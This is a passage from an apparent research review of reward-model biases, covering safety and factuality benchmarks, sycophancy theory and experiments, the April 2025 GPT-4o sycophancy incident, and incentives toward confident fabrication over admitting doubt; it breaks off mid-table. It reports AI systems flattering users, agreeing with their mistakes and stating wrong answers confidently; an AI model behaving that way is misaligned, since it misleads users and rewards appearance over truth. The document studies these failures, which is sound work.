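Which harmful outputs a reward model penalises also depends on the comparison data it was trained on. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two collections of preferences. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. For all five starting models, training on Skywork gave higher safety scores and training on Tulu gave higher factuality scores. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct,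 the reward model trained on Skywork scored 92.0% on safety and 62.5% on factuality, while the one trained on Tulu scored 86.7% and 75.4%. Changing the comparison data can therefore make a reward model better at rejecting unsafe answers but worse at rejecting false ones. The collections differ in size and prompts as well as in who labelled them, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels caused the higher factuality scores.

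Some of the benchmark's official answers are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the responses of 114 models to find questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the official answer. They flagged 10% of the factuality questions they analysed in RewardBench 2 and 7% of the safety questions. Across all the benchmarks they studied, about 81% of flagged questions had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the others. They relied mainly on GPT-5.4 to judge the answers, since checking about 20,000 questions by hand was impractical. Bad labels lower the scores in both domains, but they can explain only 2 or 3 points of the 16-point difference between the factuality and safety scores.

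One flagged question about business etiquette in Japan, from an older benchmark, shows how a falsehood can get into the labels. The answer labelled as better says that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Land and Bikel attribute the label to an automatic judge that favoured longer answers.

Land and Bikel also found a reason to doubt the top score in the table. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B outperformed all the other models evaluated. But on preference questions with flagged labels, it agreed with the official answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. This unusual agreement may mean that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the developers haven't released the training data.

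High safety scores may also be fragile. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of benchmark questions and found weaknesses on safety in nearly all the models. RewardBench 2 exposed more of these weaknesses than the older RM-Bench. So reward models usually penalise an openly unsafe answer in a standard test, but they may not do so when a user words the request differently.

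None of this measures how reward models treat insults or unearned praise. The safety set is mostly about whether to comply with a request, and no domain of RewardBench 2 tests flattery.

### What if the reward measures only helpfulness?

An answer can be openly dangerous and still be exactly what the user asked for. If raters are told to judge only helpfulness, they may prefer clear instructions for making a weapon to a refusal, even though they can see the harm.

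*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI accounts for both safety and helpfulness when it rewards responses in training. One score, from 0 to 1, measures whether a response follows the safety rules, and another measures how helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. The final reward combines the two scores so that a response with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is.

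Suppose that dangerous instructions get 1 for helpfulness and a safe alternative gets 0.5. With helpfulness as the only reward, a tilt at β = 4 multiplies the odds of the dangerous answer over the safe one by 7.4. If the safety score reduces the dangerous answer's reward to 0 and leaves the safe one's at 0.5, the same tilt divides those odds by 7.4. But this works only if the safety scorer detects the danger. An invented citation or a flattering reply to a mistaken user may break no safety rule, and would then keep its full helpfulness reward.

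Training on helpfulness alone can also make a reward model more likely to approve answers that only look helpful. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The helpfulness-trained models did best on ordinary tests of helpfulness, but the harmlessness-trained models did better on tests that penalise such answers, including the factuality set of RewardBench 2.

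This is surprising, because harmlessness data is not mainly about factual accuracy. One possible explanation is that helpfulness comparisons teach a reward model to favour features that usually go with good answers, such as directness and detail, which misleading answers can also have. But the harmlessness-trained models did worse when the right response was to answer rather than refuse. Models trained on both kinds of data didn't consistently match the specialised ones, so adding harmlessness data isn't a complete solution.

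### When do comparisons favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues work out which feature of raters' choices produces a mean reward gap between responses that agree with a user's mistake and responses that correct it. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the base model's responses into these two groups. A mixed pair contains one response from each group. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two corrections, can't by themselves show whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

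Let y₁ be a random agreeing response and y₀ a random correction, both from the base model. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

B = average of log(P(y₁ beats y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ beats y₀)))

Theorem 4 applies when the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly:

mean reward gap > 0 if and only if B > 0

The proof takes one step. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for each mixed pair equal the reward difference r(y₁) − r(y₀). Averaging over all mixed pairs gives the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of corrections, so B doesn't just have the same sign as the mean reward gap but equals it. (The paper states the theorem for a wider family of models, in which another function replaces the log-odds.)

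B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that agreement wins 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and only 2% of the time in the tenth. Perhaps one agreeing response in ten flatters the user so crudely that almost every rater rejects it. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but

B = 0.9 × log(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × log(0.02/0.98) ≈ 0.365 − 0.389 ≈ −0.02

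Corrections therefore earn the higher mean reward. One lopsided result outweighs nine mild ones because log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that corrections can have the higher mean however often agreement wins, as long as it doesn't always win.

That sounds reassuring, but it protects against sycophancy only under an extremely weak tilt. Let every correction score 0. Nine agreeing responses in ten then score 0.41, and the tenth scores −3.89. If the base model agrees with the user 20% of the time, the earlier formulas give these results:

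| Method | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Base distribution | 20% |
| Tilt at β = 1 | 25% |
| Tilt at β = 4 | 53% |
| Best-of-2 | 33% |

The tilt makes agreement rarer only when β is below about 0.03. Above that, the low score of crude flattery no longer offsets the higher scores of other agreeing responses, as with abuse in the five-class example. Best-of-2 has the same problem more severely because it ignores the size of the margin, so an ordinary agreeing response that raters prefer 60% of the time wins every such comparison.

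Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which requires log-odds to add up. If we know how often A beats B and how often B beats C, the model fixes how often A beats C. Theorem 5 covers preferences that break this rule:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the raters' actual win probabilities and the fitted model's. The theorem assumes that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Agreement is therefore certain to earn the higher mean reward if B is larger than the last term.

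With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, that term is 0.22. B would exceed it if agreement won a little over 56% of the time in every mixed pair. If some comparisons are as lopsided as 98 to 2, δ can be at most 0.02, so the term rises to about 1.02 and the required win rate to about 74%. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a few comparisons are very one-sided.

Shapira and colleagues also give an example, with two agreeing responses and two corrections, in which a poor fit reverses the sign. One agreeing response beats one correction 98% of the time, which makes B positive, at about 0.32. But the other win rates don't fit any set of Bradley–Terry scores, and the best-fitting scores average about 0.07 higher for corrections. A positive B is therefore good evidence of a reward for agreement only if the reward model also predicts the raters' choices well.

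### Do raters share the mistake, or do they like the support?

Raters can prefer answers that agree with the user for two reasons. In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. A rater who believes this myth may choose the agreeing answer because it looks correct, while one who knows better may still choose it because it seems kinder or more supportive. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs even after researchers control for truthfulness, which suggests that shared mistakes don't fully explain the preference.

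Both reasons make B larger, so the statistic can't distinguish between them, even though they call for different remedies. Fact-checking tools or better-informed raters should help with shared mistakes, but would do less about raters' preference for supportive answers. Balancing the data between opposing views may not help with that preference either. If raters like to see users affirmed, B can be positive for users on both sides, and the reward model can learn that agreement is good whatever the user believes.

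The distinction also affects who should label the data. In some systems, the person who wrote a prompt also chooses between the responses to it. That person holds the mistaken belief by definition, but an independent rater may not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but don't test, that reward models trained on users' own labels will be more sycophantic than those trained on independent labels. To test it directly, researchers could have prompt writers and independent raters label the same pairs, then compare B for the two groups. Even if the conjecture is right, independent labelling would do little about misconceptions that most people share.

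## How often do reward models prefer agreement with a user's mistake?

The rate varies between reward models. In two recent tests of public reward models, agreeing with a user's mistake earned the higher reward on about a quarter to three-fifths of questions. Whether tilting makes agreement more common overall also depends on how often the language model agreed beforehand.

### Early evidence from human choices and Claude 2

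In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness data to find out which qualities raters reward. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would choose a response, all else being equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

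Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But a 56% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, and a tilt at β = 4 would then multiply the odds by 2.6.

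The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They drew up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used best-of-N to pick one. They measured three behaviours:

- feedback sycophancy, or judging a text more favourably when the user claims to like it
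- answer sycophancy, or changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess
- mimicry, or discussing a poem under the wrong poet's name because the user gave that name

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also repeated the best-of-N selection using the same reward model, but with an exchange added to the start of each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The ordinary reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than this truth-prompted version, but it still reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry compared with no selection. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose.

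Mimicry fell under best-of-N sampling but rose during training, although both used the same reward model. The two experiments started from different language models, and training also covered many other kinds of prompt, so the reward model alone doesn't determine whether mimicry rises or falls. Sharma and colleagues add that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and that training with a reward model that strongly penalised it should have removed it.

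A further experiment used 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked what the assistant thought. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

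The 95% figure may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement, since the bare correction gave no reasons. Even the 45% figure comes from a comparison that favoured agreement, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates but hadn't selected the corrections this way.

Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They hadn't written the prompts, so having independent labellers didn't prevent these mistakes.

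Finally, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies to each prompt. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply still agreed with the user about 75% of the time. A scorer that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. In most of that 25%, probably none of the 4,096 replies corrected the user, so a better reward model could not have helped.

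### Most prompts favour correction, but a minority can still raise the total

Shapira and colleagues measured the mean reward gap directly, using Sharma and colleagues' published questions on trivia, popular misconceptions and algebra. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer. In others, the user challenges the assistant's previous answer by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

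For each prompt, the researchers sampled 128 responses from instruction-tuned models, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user's view and 64 with a hidden instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

Correcting the user's mistake had a higher average reward than agreeing with it on most prompts, which is somewhat reassuring, but agreement had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

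The hidden instructions make the size of this share uncertain. They changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone could produce a positive gap even if agreement had no effect on its scores. The theory also requires the responses that a model gives without special instructions, and these may earn different scores. Some prompts contain no clear mistake, such as one that asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

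The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts how selection changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N to a different instruction-tuned model without telling it to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average and fell on the others.

This supports the mean-gap rule, and gaps measured on one model's responses predicted the direction for another's. But the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses, so the result doesn't show that a gap measured with one reward model predicts the effect of using another. The researchers also found that a public PPO-trained version of the language model was more sycophantic than the version before PPO. This is weaker evidence, because they don't establish that PPO used any of the reward models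 they had measured.

Tilting doesn't always reduce sycophancy overall, even when correction scores higher than agreement on most prompts. As an invented example, suppose that agreement scores one point higher than correction on 35% of prompts and one point lower on the other 65%, and that the model agrees with the user 20% of the time on every prompt before tilting.

| Tilt strength β | Agreement where it scores higher | Agreement where it scores lower | Agreement overall |
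|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 8.4% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 3.3% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 93.2% | 0.5% | 32.9% |

Agreement starts at 20%, so it can fall by at most 20 points on the prompts that favour correction, but it can rise by up to 80 on the others. As the tilt gets stronger, the overall rate approaches 35%, the share of prompts on which agreement scores higher. A model that started at 50% would also end up near 35%, so the same reward model would make it less sycophantic. This may partly explain why best-of-N reduced mimicry in the Claude experiment, where the starting model already repeated many users' mistakes.

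### Do better reward models agree with fewer mistakes?

The reward models in that experiment were fairly small. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time, on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, because deferring to the user can be reasonable when the model can't identify the right answer itself.

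They then had the user suggest an answer in a sentence added to each question, and scored short replies of the form "The answer is ...". The table shows how often each reward model scored the user's answer above the alternative. An ideal reward model would do so 0% of the time when the user was wrong and 100% when the user was right.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's right answer |
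|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 85.4% | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 69.8% | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.4% | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Accuracy on the general benchmark only partly predicted how often a model preferred the user's wrong answer. The AllenAI model was 10 points more accurate than the smallest Skywork model, but it preferred the wrong answer more often. It also preferred nearly all of the user's right answers, which suggests that its scores depended heavily on agreement with the user.

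Much of the DeBERTa model's apparent sycophancy (63.3%) may come from unstable scores. When the user suggested the right answer, the model preferred it only 60.2% of the time, even though it had scored that answer highest without the suggestion. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was also close to the 25% expected from guessing. The AllenAI model is therefore the clearer case of a reward for agreement.

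How often reward models preferred the user's mistake depended heavily on the subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the user's wrong answer on 51.0% of school mathematics questions but only 11.7% of questions in PlausibleQA, a set whose wrong options are chosen to look plausible. Four of the five reward models had their highest rate on school mathematics. An average across subjects can therefore hide the subject where users are most likely to have their mistakes confirmed.

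The replies in this test were much simpler than real ones. They contained no reasoning, and the correct reply didn't mention the user's mistake. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, corrections were much more likely to win when they included an explanation, so these reward models might do better with fuller replies. Persuasive arguments for the wrong answer could have the opposite effect. Fein and colleagues also compared fixed replies rather than selecting from a language model's own output, so their percentages don't predict how often a tilted model would agree.

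### How sycophantic are pretrained models?

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes an early dispute over whether pretrained models are already sycophantic. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor reduced this. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. One possible explanation is that the models in the original study were not purely pretrained and had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant.

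*Locating Sycophancy* notes that Google's larger pretrained PaLM models were sycophantic. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that instruction tuning increased sycophancy further. Flan-PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than PaLM-8B, the pretrained model it came from.

Models with public checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) allow a more direct comparison. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three tests on three such models. The first measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the user objected. The second measured how often it sided with the user on a matter of opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct advice.

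| Test | Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
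| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

All three pretrained models shared the user's opinion more than 70% of the time. Social sycophancy rose sharply by the end of instruction tuning and changed little afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models.

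It is weaker evidence about what a biased reward model can do, because these developers trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may also have entered indirectly, since some of the instruction-tuning data came from more advanced models that had themselves gone through preference training. They also found that, in all three model families, preferred responses activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones did. The preference data therefore favoured sycophancy to some extent, even though the scores often didn't rise.

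An average can also stay the same while behaviour on individual questions changes. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training paths, each leading from pretraining to a released open model. Each test conversation contained a short moral story, a verdict the researchers had written for the assistant, and a user who then disagreed or expressed doubt. Most models already yielded to the user before instruction tuning. Later training raised the average rate of yielding in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 11 percentage points.

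But the questions on which a model yielded most changed considerably during this later training. For Tülu 3 8B, using the pattern after preference training to predict the final model's pattern removed 85% of the remaining error. Using the pattern from a different model trained from the same pretrained one removed only 19%. This fits the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which selection raised sycophancy on some prompts and lowered it on others. It doesn't show that a reward gap caused the changes, because Huang and Cai didn't measure one.

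### Why do measurements of pretrained models disagree?

"Sycophancy" covers different behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, comparing a wrong claim placed before the question with an objection made after the model had answered.

Every pretrained model shifted towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Some of this shift had little to do with deference. Merely mentioning that an option was on the list produced between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

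The results were different when the user objected with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three pretrained models that the researchers could measure mostly kept their correct answers, while all the later versions gave them up more often. The Tülu models did this most often straight after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced it.

That conflicts with the high rates that Yang and colleagues and Huang and Cai found in pretrained models, but the tests differed. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful objections, including ones with citations. Huang and Cai made the model defend a verdict it might never have chosen. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection to a correct answer that the model had chosen itself.

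The word "pretrained" is also less clear than it used to be, because some developers now include instructions and answers in the later part of pretraining. Before OLMo 3 7B began training on such data, its probability of changing a verdict was 0.24 higher when the user stated an opinion than when the user sent a neutral message. Within 2,000 steps of starting that training, the difference rose to 0.59. Results from older pretrained models may therefore not apply to newer ones.

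Evidence from inside a model also suggests that instruction tuning builds on mechanisms for sycophantic agreement that already exist after pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten early heads with the strongest effect on sycophantic agreement were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten strongest late heads. The strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect after instruction tuning, while the effect of the late heads barely changed.

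### How firmly does the model hold the right answer?

Yao and colleagues also separate two quantities that a simple count of changed answers mixes together. The gap is the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the wrong one when the user makes no claim. The push is how much of that gap the user's claim removes. A tilt adds β times the reward difference, so with two possible answers the log-odds of the user's wrong answer become

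push − gap + β · (reward of the wrong answer − reward of the correct answer)

The wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one when this total is positive. Suppose the gap is 3, which makes the correct answer about 20 times as likely, and the user's claim reduces it by 1. If the wrong answer scores half a point higher, it becomes more likely once β exceeds 4. If the gap were 6 instead, β would have to exceed 10.

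The choice of starting model therefore matters. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's preferred answer over the next option by about two to twenty. A post-trained model can therefore change its answer less often than a pretrained one, even if the user's claim pushes both equally hard. It would also take a stronger tilt to make the post-trained model agree with the mistake, as long as the claim comes before the question.

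The protection often disappears once a conversation is under way. When the user responded to a correct answer by naming a wrong alternative, every instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5's released version changed only about a quarter of them. A reward model that favours agreement would therefore have little room to make OLMo 2 worse in these conversations, but it could do more damage to Qwen2.5.

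### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product involved training with several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update the company released to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

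OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users gave responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

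An example with invented numbers, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones, shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores agreement half a point below correction, and the user-feedback reward scores it one point above. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the combined gap is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35, so correction scores higher. If its weight falls to 60%, the gap becomes 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = +0.1, and agreement scores higher.

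The thumbs-up data also came from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in such data. But the episode can't confirm their conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once, reported no results with the feedback signal removed, and called its explanation an early assessment.

Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. The A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so they could have had the same bias. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to launch the model because users had responded well.

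OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

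## Do reward models prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest admission of doubt?

Reward models often prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of doubt. In the most direct test, five public reward models generally scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it opened with a hedge, and a confident wrong answer often scored higher than a hedged correct one. There is much less evidence that reward models favour invented details over true ones. Tilting can only make fabrications more common if the base distribution already contains them, so it helps to know first how they arise there.

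### Why does the base distribution contain fabrications?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining leads to some false statements even if the training text contains none. They compare writing valid text with recognising it. A model that writes only valid text could also serve as a classifier: treat a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and as false otherwise. So if no classifier can separate the true statements from the false ones, a well-fitted language model will produce false ones too. In the simplest case, without prompts, they prove that

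share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ

The classification error is measured on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors chosen at random. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It takes the statements to which the model assigns high probability and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling its probabilities for those statements up or down.

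For facts that follow no pattern a model could learn, such as the birthdays of obscure people, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

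This doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never fabricates, but it also doesn't reproduce the distribution of ordinary text, which is the goal of pretraining. The result therefore applies to calibrated pretrained models, and later training can break the calibration. Kalai and colleagues also list other sources of error, including models poorly suited to a task and falsehoods in the training text.

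### Does grading keep fabrications alive?

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that, after pretraining, guessing is always a better strategy than admitting ignorance on most benchmarks. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained fabrications.

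"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.5 the deduction is one point, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the model would score higher by abstaining, which earns zero.

The first claim is a theorem about pretraining, while the second is an argument about incentives that the paper doesn't train any models to test. These incentives also work differently from a biased reward model. For example, suppose a model asked for an obscure person's birthday says "I don't know" 60% of the time and otherwise names one of the 365 dates at random.

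| Distribution | Correct date | Wrong date | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1% | 39.9% | 60.0% |
| β = 2, only the correct date scores 1 | 0.8% | 39.6% | 59.6% |
| β = 2, every date scores 1 | 0.2% | 82.9% | 16.9% |

In the second row, a perfect grader gives both a wrong date and "I don't know" a score of 0, so tilting doesn't change the odds between them. This grading encourages fabrication only when the model has to learn a general policy for questions whose answers it doesn't know. It can't learn to guess only when it will be right, so it learns to guess whenever it doesn't know.

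The third row describes a reward model that gives specific answers higher scores but can't check whether they are correct. It more than doubles the share of false dates, even though it scores them no higher than true ones. The odds of the correct date against the wrong ones stay at 1 to 364, as in the base distribution.

### What does a hedge cost?

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models as in their sycophancy experiment. They compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...", using the same answer in both. A reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible replies as follows:

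direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong

The next table shows how far the models were from this ideal, which would be 100% in the first two columns of results. Those columns are averages over four sets of questions, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the correct answer was hedged.

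| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |

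On average, all five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the model preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one less than half the time.

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, according to the paper's breakdown by model, although its text gives the drop as 22.6%. Hedged correct answers won about 44% of comparisons on average, so direct ones must have won about 66%. Hedging therefore reduced the reward models' accuracy by roughly a third.

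A simple example shows why a fixed penalty for hedging does damage. Suppose that a correct answer scores *a* points more than a wrong one, and that hedging lowers the score by *h* points either way. The direct wrong answer always beats the hedged wrong answer, and it also beats the hedged correct answer if *h* is larger than *a*. With *a* = 1 and *h* = 1.5, a tilt at β = 4 multiplies the odds of the direct wrong answer over the hedged correct one by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. The penalty does harm when the doubt is justified, but not when the model hedges a correct answer it should have stated plainly.

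The real reward models' bias against hedging barely depended on whether they could identify the correct answer. Fein and colleagues separately tested questions on which a reward model had ranked a wrong answer above the correct one. The four newer models still preferred the direct version of the correct answer over the hedged version at least 79% of the time, except for the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which did so 23.5% of the time.

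The experiment used short replies with one fixed hedge, and most of the questions had definite answers. A hedge may sound odd before the answer to a school mathematics problem, and the newer models gave it the largest penalty on those problems. The experiment also didn't include a plain "I don't know". Human raters penalised refusals more than factual errors in the study by Hosking and colleagues, so such a reply might score even lower than a hedged answer, but that is a guess.

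### Does this make trained models overconfident?

In an earlier experiment, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) expressed confidence with numbers instead of hedges. They took pairs of responses from the original RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each response, between 0 and 3 for low confidence and between 7 and 10 for high. They tested ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model that was trained directly on preferences and can also score responses.

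When the two responses differed only in their confidence score, both models consistently favoured the one with high confidence, whether the benchmark labels the response as better or worse. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

Leng and colleagues also asked language models to rate their own confidence after answering multiple-choice questions. Two models trained on preferences gave mostly high ratings, while their versions from before that training gave a wider range. This comparison alone can't show that the reward caused the change.

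In their training experiment, they fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then used it for PPO. A control run with the same prompts and the original reward model produced a less well-calibrated language model, so the change in reward affected calibration. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B trained with the corrected reward had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can carry over to a language model's stated confidence, but it doesn't show that the biased reward makes models invent more facts.

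Fein and colleagues repeated the scoring test with the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favour particular numbers. For each question, they recorded which label the reward model scored highest when attached to the correct answer. They then measured how strongly this label correlated with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the rest, which would give a strong positive correlation.

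The uncorrected correlations were weak:

| Reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
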